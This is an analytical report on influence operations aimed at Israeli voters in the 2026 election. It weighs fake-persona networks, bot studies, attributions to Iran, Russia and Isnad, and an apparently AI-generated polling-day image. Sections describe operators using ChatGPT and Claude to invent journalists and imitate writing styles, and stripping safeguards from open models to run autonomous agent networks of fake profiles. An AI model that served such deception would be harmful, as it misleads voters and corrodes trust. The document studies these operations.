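
Between July and October 2026, four publications described foreign activity aimed at Israelis on a much larger scale than the individual cases of "Daniel Omer" and the Lazimi fan group. FakeReporter supplied material for at least two of the publications, so they are not four independent discoveries. Much of the activity they describe is not Iranian.

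### Fake Israelis on every side

The earliest report came from FakeReporter and the Brandeis Institute, an Israeli research institute. Feuer presented it in Ynet at the end of July, and his article came out in English on 1 August. He describes fake profiles posing as Israelis from every political camp, on every platform. Their targets include the right, the left, ultra-Orthodox Jews, Arabs, the police and the Central Elections Committee. He names Iranians, Russians, Chinese and Qataris among the operators, so a profile in the report is not necessarily Iranian.

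Feuer also writes that most of the networks attacked the right-wing government, and that they tried to weaken trust in public institutions, spread despair and encourage Israelis to emigrate. He credits this to "the study" in a passage about the State Comptroller's audit, so the finding may be the auditor's rather than FakeReporter's. Either way, it doesn't show that the operators wanted the opposition to win, because anyone who wants Israelis to distrust their state has a reason to attack whoever is governing it.

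Feuer's main example, "Rebecca Elia", shows how hard it can be to tell which country is behind such a profile. Ynet had described the same profile in its article on the 60 or so resurfacing accounts. It had a local biography that named a Tel Aviv high school, and it often replaced its photos with pictures of a different woman. It urged people to join "Patriotic Israelis", a Telegram group created by another fake profile. The group mixed Iranian propaganda with posts by real Israelis who did not know what they had joined.

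The changing photos are good evidence that Elia was fake. The evidence of a connection to Iran is less direct, because it depends on what was published by a group that the profile recommended. Real people recommend groups they don't run, although it would be odd for one fake profile to promote another fake profile's group by chance. The operators knew the network had been exposed, since they locked some of its profiles and temporarily deactivated others. Elia still had an enthusiastic following in the summer of 2026.

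### The bots that came back

On 4 October, the public broadcaster Kan aired an investigation by the journalist Ayala Hasson, based on a study by an American company. Israel National News' *Political interference* (2026) summarises it without naming the company. The investigation gives separate figures for October 2023 and for the election.

According to the study, some 40,000 bots spread anti-Israel messages during the Hamas-led attack, drawing about 531 million views in 48 hours. Some of the messages used real footage with false descriptions. One, which received millions of views, showed the abduction of the Bibas family and claimed that the gunmen were helping them. That message appeared three years before polling day, so it does not explain what FakeReporter meant when it listed the use of Shiri Bibas's likeness among its election-day findings.

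The total averages roughly 13,000 views per bot over two days. Few fake accounts have an audience near that size, so a small number of posts probably produced most of the views, perhaps because real people with large followings shared them. The audience was also worldwide, so the figure is a poor guide to how many Israelis saw the messages.

For the election, the company examined about 55,000 profiles that took part in Israeli political discussion and classified tens of thousands of them as bots, which implies at least 20,000, or more than a third. Israel National News does not explain how the company identified bots or chose the profiles. A method that relies on frequent posting and repeated wording could mistake keen party volunteers for bots, and a sample that began with suspicious replies would contain far more bots than Israeli political debate as a whole. FakeReporter had counted just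 over 130 bots on X during the 2026 war. The two counts cover different things, but the gap is large enough to make the company's method very important.

Some of the accounts active in October 2023 went quiet and then resumed before the election campaign. Some of these had changed their language and persona and now posed as Israelis. The summary does not give the number of accounts that resumed, so 40,000 is not a count of bots that interfered in the election. Old accounts are for sale, so one that returns with a new name, language and subject may well have a new operator.

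The study linked "a significant portion" of the influence operations to Iranian actors and others to Qatar and Turkey. Its published summary did not break down the election accounts by country. The bots mostly replied to genuine Israelis with extreme messages. The company found them in discussions about parties across the spectrum, but in all the examples they either attacked Netanyahu or praised his rivals. The researchers warned that bots gathering around a politician do not show that the politician's party runs them.

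### Three operations in one report

The Institute for National Security Studies (INSS), a think tank in Tel Aviv, produced the most detailed of the four mappings. Mako's *איראן, רוסיה והאחים המוסלמים* (2026) ("Iran, Russia and the Muslim Brotherhood") covered the INSS report on 22 October, five days before the vote. In the report, David Siman-Tov, Danny Citrinowicz, Amit Cohen, Reut David, Gitit Bar-On and Amit Sharon described Iranian activity, Russia's Doppelgänger operation, and Isnad, an operation that Mako describes as identified with the Muslim Brotherhood.

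The institute itself tracked Isnad on X, using a collection tool from the company Xpoz. For the rest, it drew on FakeReporter's documentation and on research by Golden Owl and Alethea, two companies that work from publicly available information, and by ClearSky, a cybersecurity firm. The report is therefore partly a synthesis of others' work, and its Iranian material is only as reliable as the attributions it took from them.

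The researchers distinguish between trying to influence an election directly and using an election period to step up an existing effort, and they place most of the activity in the second category. It began before the campaign, they expect it to continue afterwards, and they think changing votes was a secondary aim, if it was an aim at all. The messages exploited disputes over responsibility for the 7 October attack, the conscription of ultra-Orthodox men, religion and the state, foreign relations and trust in the country's leaders. They often contradicted one another because they addressed different audiences, but all of them conveyed suspicion and despair.

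This judgement is more restrained than the one co-author Citrinowicz (2026) made in July in *How Iran is preparing to influence Israel's elections*, which said that Iranian operations against the democratic process had already begun. That article also discussed Israelis whom Iran had recruited to spread its messages. This kind of research misses recruited Israelis who post from their personal accounts, because there is no false identity to find.

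On 26 October, the American-funded broadcaster Alhurra published *Iran-Linked Accounts Pose as Israelis Before Vote, Researchers Say* (Rad, 2026). The researchers warned that the riskiest period might come after the polls closed. Rad also reported that the Shin Bet had announced the removal of several accounts on 22 October, the day of Mako's article, but had not named the countries behind them. The agency did not say that it had taken down Iranian accounts, though the headline and the removals together could suggest this.

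| Published | Research by | What it describes | Countries or movements named |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of July | FakeReporter and the Brandeis Institute | Fake Israelis from all camps, including "Rebecca Elia" | Iran, Russia, China, Qatar |
| 4 October | An American company, for Kan | 40,000 bots in October 2023, and tens of thousands among 55,000 profiles in Israeli political discussion | Iran, Qatar, Turkey |
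| 22 October | INSS, using FakeReporter and several companies | Iranian activity, Isnad and Doppelgänger | Iran, the Muslim Brotherhood, Russia |
| 26 October | Researchers cited by Rad | Accounts posing as Israelis | Iran |

The July and INSS reports overlap because FakeReporter co-wrote one and supplied evidence for the other. Where they agree about an Iranian persona, they may be repeating the same judgement. Kan's investigation had a separate source, but nobody has published a common list of accounts, so it is unclear whether its bots include profiles that FakeReporter had already found. Both groups found dormant accounts that returned under new names, but many operators use that trick. Rad's article reports on research, so its accounts should not simply be added to the others. The four sources cannot be reliably combined into a total number of Iranian accounts.

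### Miriam Kozak

A persona called "Miriam Kozak" had more than 20,000 followers on X, and its posts drew millions of views. Mako reports that the persona also ran a Facebook group that expressed support for Naama Lazimi and published inflammatory material made with AI. Being on both platforms made the persona look more like a real person.

The group is very probably the one that Lazimi complained about. If so, Kozak was already active by late 2025, when FakeReporter warned the Knesset about the group. The AI-generated posts are a new detail. Mako does not describe them individually, so it is unclear whether they were images, videos or text.

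The persona also addressed the war. Earlier in 2026, Ynetnews' *Iran’s propaganda machine is already operating inside Israel* named Kozak alongside the Hebrew website of Iran Hayom. Its main themes were fear, demoralisation and the claim that the war was a political manoeuvre by Israel's leaders and Donald Trump. A network built around "Sara Aviram", the profile that had spread deepfakes of Netanyahu in 2025, spread the same message.

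The Kozak persona stayed active for months after the press named it, through most of the campaign. X removed the account only in mid-October, about two weeks before the election, after FakeReporter asked it to. By then, many of its followers would already have absorbed or shared its messages.

The sources disagree about how certain the Iranian connection is. Ynetnews presented Kozak as part of Iran's propaganda effort and reported in late 2025 that an Iranian operator had created and run the Lazimi group. Mako later called the persona entirely foreign but only possibly Iranian. If Kozak ran the group, the two attributions should be about equally certain. FakeReporter may have become less sure, Mako may have chosen its words more carefully, or more than one person may have managed the group. Until someone explains the difference, "foreign, with a suspected link to Iran" describes Kozak better,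 and the case for calling the fan group Iranian looks slightly weaker than it did.

### Telling Iran, Isnad and Doppelgänger apart

The Iranian activity in these reports relies mainly on invented Israelis and on Hebrew channels that look like news outlets. Personas such as Elia and Kozak pose as ordinary angry citizens and build a following slowly. Iran has also reached Israelis by text message. Feuer reports that, according to the State Comptroller's audit, Iran and the Lebanese armed group Hezbollah sent about 5 million messages in September 2024 that falsely ordered people to take shelter at once.

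Isnad calls itself a grassroots movement, and Al-Monitor reports that an exiled Egyptian activist founded it. Siman-Tov (2025) writes in *The ISNAD Campaign in the Israel–Iran War* that it presents itself as aligned with the Muslim Brotherhood, the Islamist organisation from which Hamas emerged, and that its purpose is to help Hamas in the Gaza war. It uses fake Israeli profiles so that criticism of the war seems to come from inside Israel.

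Doppelgänger is best known for its copies of leading Western news sites, which its operators fill with disinformation about the war in Ukraine. The Jerusalem Institute for Strategy and Security (JISS) described a Doppelgänger operation in Israel and asked whether Russia would intensify it before the 2026 election. At the time, it judged the Russian campaign to be low in intensity but easy to expand. The INSS report found Doppelgänger active in Israeli online discussion as the vote approached.

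In practice these differences are hard to see. During the June 2025 war, Isnad's accounts circulated doctored images of burning buildings that exaggerated the damage in Israel, while Iranian-backed channels shared fake videos of missile strikes. A researcher who sorted accounts by message would probably put them all in one network.

Technical evidence might not separate them easily either. If Isnad really depends on volunteers, they could be posting from their own phones in several countries, with no shared server or recovery number to find. An Iranian team could also copy Isnad's slogans, and researchers who recognised them would wrongly attribute the posts to Isnad.

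Fake news sites are also hard to attribute. Iran Hayom copied the branding of a real Israeli newspaper, much as the Russian campaign Doppelgänger does, and Ynetnews describes Iranian tactics as drawing directly on campaigns of that kind. A copied masthead is therefore weaker evidence of Russian involvement than it used to be. The operations differ in who registered and maintained the site, which readers cannot see on the page.

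In August 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reported that the company had banned ChatGPT accounts originating in Russia that promoted the International Burke Institute, which describes itself as an "expert community" based in Israel. Someone relying on the institute's public claims might have thought it was Israeli, and someone expecting Iranian interference might have wrongly suspected Iran.

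According to Mako, INSS found no evidence that Isnad, Doppelgänger and the Iranian operators coordinated with one another in Israel. They all exploited existing disputes among Israelis, so an account could repeat another operation's post because it was useful, without any need to coordinate.

### Seven journalists who did not exist

The best-documented Iranian use of AI in this period, an operation OpenAI called "Bogus Bylines", had little to do with Israeli voters. On 8 October, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described how the operators invented seven journalists and placed work under their names in real publications. OpenAI could see what the operators had typed into ChatGPT, a kind of evidence that FakeReporter and INSS rarely have.

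Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026) explains that the operators connected through VPN services, which hide a user's location, and wrote their instructions in Persian. They would give ChatGPT an English draft and ask it to check the text against a particular outlet's submission rules. Once the operators had approved the model's suggested changes, it wrote a covering email to the editor. Mina's *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (2026) adds that they also had it write the professional biography of "Michael Harrison", one of the seven.

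The names appeared on nearly 100 articles between July 2025 and October 2026, and the pace increased after the war began. One column by "Ervin B. Hoskins" reached the Port St. Joe Star, a weekly newspaper in Florida, through PeaceVoice, an organisation that had supplied the paper with articles for years. The publisher, David Adlerstein, found the column thoughtful and did not check who Hoskins was because he trusted PeaceVoice. PeaceVoice did not know who Hoskins was either. An editor who searched for one of these writers could have found earlier articles and social media profiles that seemed to confirm the writer's identity.

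The attribution is stronger than in most of the Israeli cases because several kinds of evidence support it. The ChatGPT accounts originated in Iran, and transparency information on Hoskins' social media profiles indicated activity there too, although his biography placed him in the United States. The Harrison name had already appeared in March, when Meta stopped an Iranian campaign. Persian instructions alone would have been much weaker evidence, since millions of Persian speakers live outside Iran.

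OpenAI judged the activity to be consistent with a commercial operator, a business that may have been working for a client. It did not conclude that the Iranian government directed the activity. The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI* begins with the words "Iran used artificial intelligence", which goes further than that evidence. "Iran-based" is accurate whether or not the client was part of the Iranian state.

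OpenAI rated the campaign four on a six-point scale of impact because it reached established outlets. One outlet that published its articles had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, though follower counts don't measure how many people read an article. The operators also posted comments in bulk. i24NEWS's *Iran-based network used AI and fake journalists to place articles* (2026) reports that these comments portrayed Israel as an unreliable ally and Iran as a victim standing up to an aggressive United States. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), campaigns that got stories into established media seemed to reach more people than those that relied on fake accounts.

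The operators' claims of success deserve little trust. The Jerusalem Post quotes OpenAI's finding that both this operation and a Russian one used "questionable or outright deceitful methodologies" to exaggerate their effectiveness. Contractors have an obvious reason to impress clients, and researchers could easily mistake their claims for measured results.

The operation in OpenAI's case was not aimed at Israeli voters. The operators worked in English and Persian, offered their articles to outlets around the world and wrote mainly about the war between the United States and Iran. One article, by "Noah Lamington" in International Policy Digest, did deal with Israeli politics, under the headline "The Knesset Revolt Netanyahu Couldn't Prevent", but an English-language foreign affairs site was unlikely to reach many undecided Israeli voters. The case shows what Iran-based operators could do with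 a commercial chatbot, but its 100 articles should not be counted as election interference.

It also marks a change of method. OpenAI's *STORM-2035* (2025) describes an earlier operation that the company considered probably Iranian. That operation used ChatGPT to write batches of short comments in English and Spanish, which accounts posing as residents of the target countries then posted on X. Writing an article that an editor will accept takes more skill than writing a short comment, and the invented journalists show that the operators could now get that skill from a model.

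Iran-related operators used other companies' models too. Mina reports that Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, published several such cases in September. In one, an operator gave Claude roughly 8,400 Telegram posts by an Iranian activist and told it to imitate his writing. The operator then used the results in conversations with people who did not realise they were dealing with an impersonator. Mina found no evidence that this and the other cases belonged to one operation. An operator could use the same technique to copy a known Israeli's style from public posts, although nobody has reported an Iranian operator doing that during the election.

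### Campaigns without a person at the keyboard

The New York Times reported in September that Iran and China had begun to run fully autonomous AI campaigns on social media. The programs open fake profiles, write posts and answer other users on X, Instagram, Facebook and TikTok with almost no human involvement. Edelson (2026) relayed the newspaper's findings for Ynet in *מטריד ומסוכן במיוחד* ("Especially disturbing and dangerous").

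The operators started with powerful Chinese AI models that anyone can download and modify. They removed the safeguards against creating fake profiles and connected the models to AI agents, programs that can operate apps and carry out long tasks by themselves. The agents created networks of thousands of profiles and kept posting from them. A person still has to choose the target and start the system, so people are responsible for what even a "fully autonomous" system does.

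OpenAI caught the operators behind the seven journalists because their drafts and instructions passed through its service, and it could close their accounts. A model running on an operator's own computer would send nothing to its developer, and no company could switch it off. Investigators would have to rely on the social media platforms' records and on any mistakes the agents made in public.

According to Edelson, Washington was mainly worried about the American midterm elections in November. His article therefore gives reason to think that Iranian operators had the means to run such a campaign in Hebrew, but it is not evidence that they did so before 27 October. Fluent replies at all hours from thousands of profiles would fit an autonomous network, but also the ordinary bots that Kan described.

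The reporting also described private Israeli campaigns of the same kind. According to Edelson's summary, a company in Tel Aviv used AI agents to control a thousand accounts that intervened in discussion of "the elections". The summary doesn't specify which country's elections. An Israeli firm can download the same Chinese models as an operator in Tehran, and their accounts would look much the same to the people arguing with them.

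## What Iranian officials and Israeli analysts say Tehran wanted

Researchers can see from fake accounts what the operators want Israelis to read, but they usually have to infer why. On 29 October 2026, two days after the vote, the British newspaper The Telegraph published more direct testimony from Iranian officials about their government's interest in the Israeli and American elections.

### The Telegraph's report

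The Telegraph quoted two unnamed officials, according to International Business Times' *Iran Is Attempting To Interfere In U.S. And Israeli Elections* (2026). One said that war meant more than missiles and guns, and that Iran was "prepared to disrupt their elections, their banking, their travel". This official said Tehran favoured no candidate but "would like to see a divided America and a divided Israel". The other said Iran had "been looking into ways to recruit agents" in both countries' election processes and had set up "powerful cyber groups" to hack their election systems.

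The Yeshiva World's *Iran Reportedly Targeted Israeli Elections With Cyber Operations* describes the officials as familiar with the operations. Neither account gives their ranks or agencies, so they may have taken part in the operations or only heard about them.

The only completed step the two officials described was the creation of the cyber groups. They said Iran was still studying recruitment, was ready to cause disruption, and hoped for a divided Israel. Neither official is quoted as saying that hackers had broken into anything. The Yeshiva World notes that the report did not identify the Israeli systems or establish that any intrusion had succeeded. Israelis vote with paper slips, so a hacker would be more likely to reach the voter register or a results website than the votes themselves.

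Other outlets based claims of different strength on the same quotes. Sky News Arabia wrote in its headline that Iran was planning to disrupt the elections. International Business Times wrote that Iran was attempting to interfere, and the Israeli news site Walla wrote that it had tried to. Walla added in its summary that the report offered no evidence that the attempts had affected the results.

In the quoted remarks, the officials don't mention fake accounts, Hebrew news channels or AI. The Telegraph's article appeared a day after FakeReporter's study, but nothing in the remarks connects the "cyber groups" to the "network infrastructure linked to Iran".

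The officials also saw an advantage in the inconclusive result. The Yeshiva World reports that they thought long coalition talks, paralysis or another election could delay Israeli decisions about further military operations and give Iran time to rebuild its air defences and missile production. Fada Hossein Maleki, a member of Iran's parliament who spoke under his own name, said that "every failure to form a government" increased the pressure on Israel in wartime. He did not say that Iran had caused the deadlock.

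### Reasons to boast

These officials' admission is weaker evidence than most admissions, because they risked little by speaking anonymously and Iran could gain from the claim even if it was false. USIP's *U.S. Intelligence on Foreign Threats to Elections* reproduces an assessment in which American intelligence agencies warned that foreign actors might "claim they have interfered in the election, even if false" to undermine trust. In late October, Likud was amplifying allegations of a stolen election, and anyone in Israel who doubted the count could quote an Iranian official on hacking.

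Iranian operators have used this tactic before. DFRLab's *Iranian election interference* (2024) describes how the Iranian company Emennet Pasargad contacted Republican officials, Donald Trump's campaign and the White House around the 2020 election. The company claimed that the Democrats planned to exploit weaknesses in election systems to submit fake ballots. This claim could do damage even if nobody broke into a system, as long as people believed that someone could. After the election, a website called "Enemies of the People" published death threats against elected officials, employees of voting system companies and Supreme Court justices, along with their personal information. American agencies attributed the site to "Iranian cyber actors".

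The officials may also have had bureaucratic or political motives. An official whose unit needs money has an incentive to call its hackers powerful. With Washington considering new strikes, an official might have wanted to suggest that Iran could retaliate without missiles. A hardliner might have wanted to embarrass colleagues who favoured negotiation. It is hard to choose between these possibilities without knowing who the officials were.

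Their statements also contain little that only an insider could have known. Israeli analysts had been writing for months that Iran wanted to divide Israelis. The statements don't include the name of a target, a date or a description of a recruit, which investigators could have checked. They are reasonable evidence that some Iranian officials think about elections in this way, but only weakly support the claim that those officials interfered in this one.

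### What Tehran says in public

The day before the vote, Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baqaei, said "it makes no difference to us" who would lead Israel, according to Naharnet's *Iran says outcome of Israeli elections 'makes no difference'* (2026). His statement doesn't deny interference, and it is compatible with the anonymous official's remark that Iran supported no candidate but wanted a divided Israel.

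Baqaei came closer to a denial on 16 November. Europa Press' *Irán achaca las denuncias sobre ciberataques y planes de asesinato* (2026) ("Iran blames reports of cyberattacks and assassination plans") quotes him accusing Israel's "disinformation apparatus" of running a campaign against Iran. He was responding to accusations about cyberattacks in Europe and plots to kill American officials, not to claims about Israel's election. He added that Iran had no reason to disrupt ordinary people's daily lives, which nearly contradicts the official who told The Telegraph that Iran was ready to disrupt banking and travel.

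In August 2024, after Microsoft reported Iranian attempts to influence the American election, Iran's mission to the United Nations called that vote "an internal matter in which Iran does not interfere", according to The Algemeiner's *Microsoft Researchers Report Iran Hackers Targeting US Officials Before Election* (2024). No Iranian official appears to have publicly said the same about Israel's 2026 election or rejected The Telegraph's account. Neither silence nor a routine denial would be good evidence of whether Iran interfered.

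### The case for division

In July, Danny Citrinowicz, the INSS researcher who later co-wrote the institute's October report, made the fullest case that Iran backed neither camp. He argued that a divided society is less able to deal with security, diplomatic and social problems, including a war with Iran, so deeper rifts in Israel help Tehran whoever wins. He expected the effort to continue even if "not a single" missile fell.

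According to Citrinowicz, dozens of people in dedicated units of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's most powerful military force, work only on influence operations, in Israel and elsewhere. They make their fake accounts differ from one another so that investigators can't easily connect them. He expected AI to be the campaign's main tool because it makes the accounts more credible, and hackers to supply stolen material for the accounts to spread.

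He predicted three stages. Before the vote, Iran would try to affect how parties organised among Jewish and Arab citizens. On election day, hidden accounts in selected social media groups would spread false stories about the voting. After the polls closed, they would cast doubt on the results. The false stories in FakeReporter's election-day study fit the second stage, but they do not show that Iran carried it out.

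Even if division helps Iran whoever wins, Tehran could still prefer one winner and work towards that result. The first stage could serve either purpose. Persuading two small parties to run separately, for example, could be meant to cause general chaos, or to defeat their camp by leaving both parties below the threshold for seats and wasting its votes.

Citrinowicz also relied on David Zini, the head of the Shin Bet. He wrote that Zini had told the Knesset's intelligence subcommittee that Iranian influence operations had already begun. Israel Hayom's *Iran plans to undermine Israel's upcoming elections* had been less definite in November 2025, describing preparations as "already underway or about to begin".

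*Iran & Turkey are trying to influence Israeli elections, officials warn* (All Israel News, 2026) gives a different account of Zini's views, published the same week. It cites a Channel 13 report that Zini told a meeting of senior officials, which may or may not have been the subcommittee meeting, that Iran and other countries were looking to interfere. People who were there said he seemed "very disturbed", and he reportedly ranked the threat second only to major terror attacks. In this account foreign states were still seeking a way to interfere, whereas in the other the operations had already begun. Neither account reports Zini saying which side Iran supported, so his warning is evidence that the agency took the threat seriously, but it doesn't support Citrinowicz's view of Iran's purpose.

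Shin Bet addressed the purpose more directly in June 2023, when it said that Iranian activity on social media was meant to deepen Israel's rifts "over the entire political spectrum" (quoted in Recorded Future, 2024). In October 2026 the agency also described a campaign to sow division and weaken national resolve, Rad reported, but it did not name Iran.

Other analysts broadly agree with Citrinowicz. JISS's *Iran’s Covert Influence Apparatus* lists deepening internal rifts among Iran's aims. David Siman-Tov told Ifrah that foreign interference did not necessarily aim to change the result. He thinks planting the idea that the election is rigged is enough. He and Citrinowicz are colleagues, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate teams would be.

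In AGSI's *Iran’s Election Interference Campaigns Against Israel and the United States*, written after the vote, Sara Bazoobandi also concluded that Iran was not pursuing a specific result. She thought it wanted to weaken trust and social cohesion, and to leave the next governments with less room to manoeuvre. She cites a European Union count of 540 incidents of foreign information manipulation in 2025, nearly half of them timed around elections, summits, protests or breaking news. Iran barely features in that count, but the timing shows why a burst of posts before an election is poor evidence that someone wants a particular winner, since elections also attract operators who only want an audience.

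### The case that Tehran wanted Netanyahu out

Netanyahu was the most prominent person to claim that Iran had a preference. He told i24NEWS (2026) on 17 October that Iran might stage security incidents to persuade Israelis that his government's military achievements were "not all that significant". He declined to disclose the intelligence behind this claim. Four days later, in an interview previewed in The Jerusalem Post's *Benjamin Netanyahu*, he said that "all the enemies of Israel want me to lose". His list included Iran's leaders, Hamas, Hezbollah, the Turkish president and the mayor of New York.

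In the same interview, Netanyahu cited warnings from military intelligence and the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence agency, that Iran and its allies were "considering ways to influence the elections". He did not mention any judgement in the warnings about whom Iran wanted to win. He also stood to gain if voters believed Iran wanted him beaten. Al-Monitor's *Netanyahu, rivals trade attacks over Iran as clock counts down* (2026) reports that he presented himself as the only leader who could "finish the job" against Tehran and portrayed Eisenkot as soft on Iran.

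Beni Sabti, an Iran expert at INSS, said in The Jerusalem Post's *New Israeli elections would be 'the best thing' that could happen* that the possibility of Netanyahu staying in power was the Iranians' "worst nightmare". He said they would have liked Netanyahu to leave politics and a new coalition to take over, because it would need time to understand Iran. According to Sabti, they fear Netanyahu most because they credit him with the wars, and they see him as a ruler like their own because he has been around since 1996.

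Sabti said Iran's leaders see all Israeli leaders as "demons", and he recalled Iranian officers and scientists disappearing every two or three weeks during Naftali Bennett's short term as prime minister. He said a second election would be the best thing that could happen to Iran. That implies a deadlock would suit Tehran best, which is close to what the officials in The Telegraph's report hoped for.

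There is a precedent for Iran both preferring an outcome and sowing discord. Kurdistan 24's *US Intelligence* reports that American intelligence officials concluded in 2024 that Iran did not want Trump re-elected, as in 2020, and was also trying to stir up discord. The Telegraph's report suggests a preference too, about who wins seats in Congress. The Iranian officials in that report claimed to support no candidate but hoped that changes in Congress would restrict Trump and complicate aid to Israel, according to The Yeshiva World.

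Sabti and Citrinowicz could both be right, because Sabti was describing what Iran's leaders would like and Citrinowicz what their operators try to achieve. The leaders could have wanted Netanyahu out of office and still judged that a few fake accounts were more likely to make Israelis angry than to change their government.

### What the posts could show

Attacks on Netanyahu can't settle the dispute, since either aim would produce them. Other content would be more informative.

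| Content to examine | If the aim was division | If the aim was Netanyahu's defeat |
|---|---|---|
| Personas posing as Netanyahu voters | Praise him and abuse his opponents | Criticise him from the right, or promote lists too small to win seats |
| Calls not to vote | Reach several camps | Reach mainly right-wing and religious voters |
| Claims of fraud | Appear whichever bloc is ahead | Appear mainly if his bloc is ahead |
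| Posts after Eisenkot's nomination on 8 November | Turn against Eisenkot too | Mostly spare Eisenkot |

The known cases point more towards an aim of dividing Israelis than of defeating Netanyahu. Ynetnews described the fan group for Naama Lazimi, an opposition lawmaker, as inflaming people who already supported her. That is an inefficient way to take votes from Netanyahu, although angry supporters may be more likely to vote. The "Daniel Omer" post outraged Netanyahu's supporters and may have helped him. FakeReporter also told Ifrah that influence campaigns had targeted West Bank settlers and Arab citizens. Targeting both groups suggests a wide effort, but a message urging settlers to stay at home would still fit a plan to defeat Netanyahu.

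The published examples of bots in Kan's investigation attacked Netanyahu or praised his rivals, which suggests instead that Tehran wanted him to lose. Praise for a rival is harder to explain as general hostility to the government. But Kan did not break its examples down by country, so they may not be Iranian. Press TV said that fake "Iranian" accounts had campaigned for Netanyahu, but nobody has tied those accounts to Iran, so they do not show that Tehran wanted him to win.

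A proper test would need every post from a network that investigators had traced to Iran through technical evidence, such as servers or login records. No one has published such a collection for this election. The evidence would have to be technical because, if investigators had identified the accounts partly by their attacks on Netanyahu, the finding that Iranian accounts attack him would be circular.

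## False content and fake accounts from sources other than Iran

Netanyahu spread the most-viewed falsehood of polling day, a picture he took from Channel 14. Before the vote, researchers also exposed two networks of fake profiles. Israeli operators seem to have run both, and one posed as Iranian.

### The crowd of Arab voters

On 27 October, Netanyahu shared on X a Channel 14 report of "unusual congestion" at polling stations in Arab towns. The accompanying picture seemed to show a crowd waiting to vote in Sakhnin. Kahan writes that FakeReporter's researchers concluded the picture was entirely AI-generated. Coalition lawmakers, including Almog Cohen, and media figures such as Yinon Magal helped spread the post, which accounted for about two-thirds of the views in the study.

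In a subheading, Kahan calls the new picture the AI version of a warning Netanyahu gave in a video on election day in 2015, when he said Arab voters were going to the polls "in droves". Kahan also reproduces a post in which Netanyahu issued an "emergency call", said that turnout was higher than usual among Arabs and low among right-wing voters, and told his supporters not to stay at home.

The Joint List, the larger of the two Arab-led lists, accused Netanyahu that afternoon of exaggerating Arab turnout with a fake image. Middle East Monitor's *Arab alliance accuses Netanyahu of using fake image to exaggerate voter turnout* (2026) appeared at 16:47 Israeli time, when people could still vote. FakeReporter's study came out a day later. The BBC later investigated and, according to Sky News Arabia, found that Netanyahu had used "fake" images to warn of heavy voting for Arab parties. FakeReporter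 and the Joint List both said specifically that AI had produced the picture, whereas "fake" could also describe a picture of a real crowd at another event.

Kahan does not describe FakeReporter's test. Visual checks for AI can mislead, as Blizovsky warned, but this picture was easier to check than most because people who had voted at the polling station would know whether such a crowd had stood there. The Joint List had an obvious interest in discrediting the post, but FakeReporter and the BBC, which had less of one, reached a similar conclusion.

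Netanyahu's written claim was partly true. EconoTimes' *Joint List Says Netanyahu Used AI-Generated Image to Portray Arab Turnout* (2026) reports that Ahmad Tibi, a Joint List lawmaker, said turnout in Arab towns was higher than in the past but still substantially lower than in Jewish towns. The picture therefore exaggerated a real but limited increase. EconoTimes illustrated its own article with an AI-generated portrait of Netanyahu, but the caption identified it as an AI illustration, whereas Channel 14's picture was meant to be evidence of a real event.

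Reports differ on where the crowd was meant to be. Kahan places it in Sakhnin, in the north. EconoTimes, relying on the Turkish news agency Anadolu, writes that Netanyahu described it as being outside a polling station in Rahat, a Bedouin city about 160 kilometres to the south.

There may have been two pictures. Sky News Arabia refers to "images" in the plural, and in Anadolu's account Netanyahu urged people to vote for Likud, which sounds more like his emergency call than the Channel 14 report he shared. But Sky News Arabia tagged its article with Sakhnin and not Rahat. Someone could also have mistakenly given one picture two locations, since the crowd was invented and had no real location. FakeReporter's view count is for the Sakhnin post, so the audience for a separate Rahat picture, if there was one, is unknown.

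Neither Netanyahu nor Channel 14 appears to have explained publicly where the picture came from. The channel reported how the picture reached Netanyahu, but not who generated it. Nothing points to a foreign source, and anyone with an ordinary image generator could have made it.

Likud had already used fabricated images to tie its opponents to Arab politicians. The Jerusalem Post described a photograph of Arab party leaders that Likud had edited to add two former prime ministers, Yair Lapid and Naftali Bennett, holding hands with them. The caption read "the serving coalition". Bennett's party promised to fight "fake news that poisons public discourse".

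In July, Netanyahu posted an AI-generated video of Eisenkot running towards a young man and then swerving away to embrace Mansour Abbas, the leader of Ra'am, the other Arab-led list. *Netanyahu AI video sparks outrage over figure resembling Eisenkot’s fallen son* (Fox, 2026) reports that many people thought the young man looked like Eisenkot's son Gal, who died in Gaza. The video was cruel if the resemblance was intentional, but few viewers would have mistaken it for a recording of a real event. The polling-day picture was more deceptive because it came with a news report about events supposedly still happening.

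### Ballot slips, a cash truck and a Druze endorsement

The other Channel 14 report that Netanyahu shared claimed that someone was spoiling the ballot slips of right-wing parties. It included a photograph of a crumpled slip and a request that voters check theirs. A party could lose a vote if a slip was damaged.

The Central Elections Committee quickly responded that a thorough check had found no evidence of systematic spoiling and that officials were dealing with isolated incidents immediately. The crumpled slip could therefore have been genuine, but one photograph could not show that anyone was targeting the right. The advice to check slips also implied to people who had seen nothing wrong that their opponents were probably cheating.

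An anonymous Telegram channel called "Israel News Without Censorship" spread a baseless story that senior Ra'am figures had brought a truck loaded with 8 million shekels in cash to hand out to voters in envelopes. At 400 shekels a vote, the price in a bribery story that circulated after the election, the money would have bought 20,000 votes, less than half the number needed for a seat. All 20,000 sellers would also have had to keep the scheme secret.

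The X account "Melukadim News" repeated an older false claim that Sheikh Muwaffaq Tarif, the spiritual leader of Israel's Druze community, had told the Druze to vote for Likud. Tarif had thanked Netanyahu some time earlier for helping Druze in Syria, and somebody had turned his message into an endorsement. Kahan mentions no AI in connection with this story or the one about the cash truck.

### After the polls closed

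After voting ended, the argument shifted from how many Arabs were voting to whether their votes were genuine. FakeReporter named Yair Netanyahu, the prime minister's son, as one of the main people spreading the claim that turnout in Arab towns was implausibly high. High turnout alone is poor evidence of fraud. Better evidence would be a polling station with more ballots than voters, or votes cast in the names of people who were abroad that day.

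Some of those who alleged fraud offered evidence, including a short phone video from Rahat. It shows young men sitting beside a white plastic table in a school courtyard, with a sheikh in a white robe standing behind them. Zommer (2026), in *שלוש פעמים פרסם ״דסק התחקירים״ של ״עד כאן״ וערוץ 14 את אותו* ("Three times, Ad Kan's 'investigations desk' and Channel 14 published the same video"), found that the story published with it changed each time.

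| Version | Publisher | Alleged offer | Party that would benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 29 October | Channel 14 | 800 shekels for two people | Ra'am |
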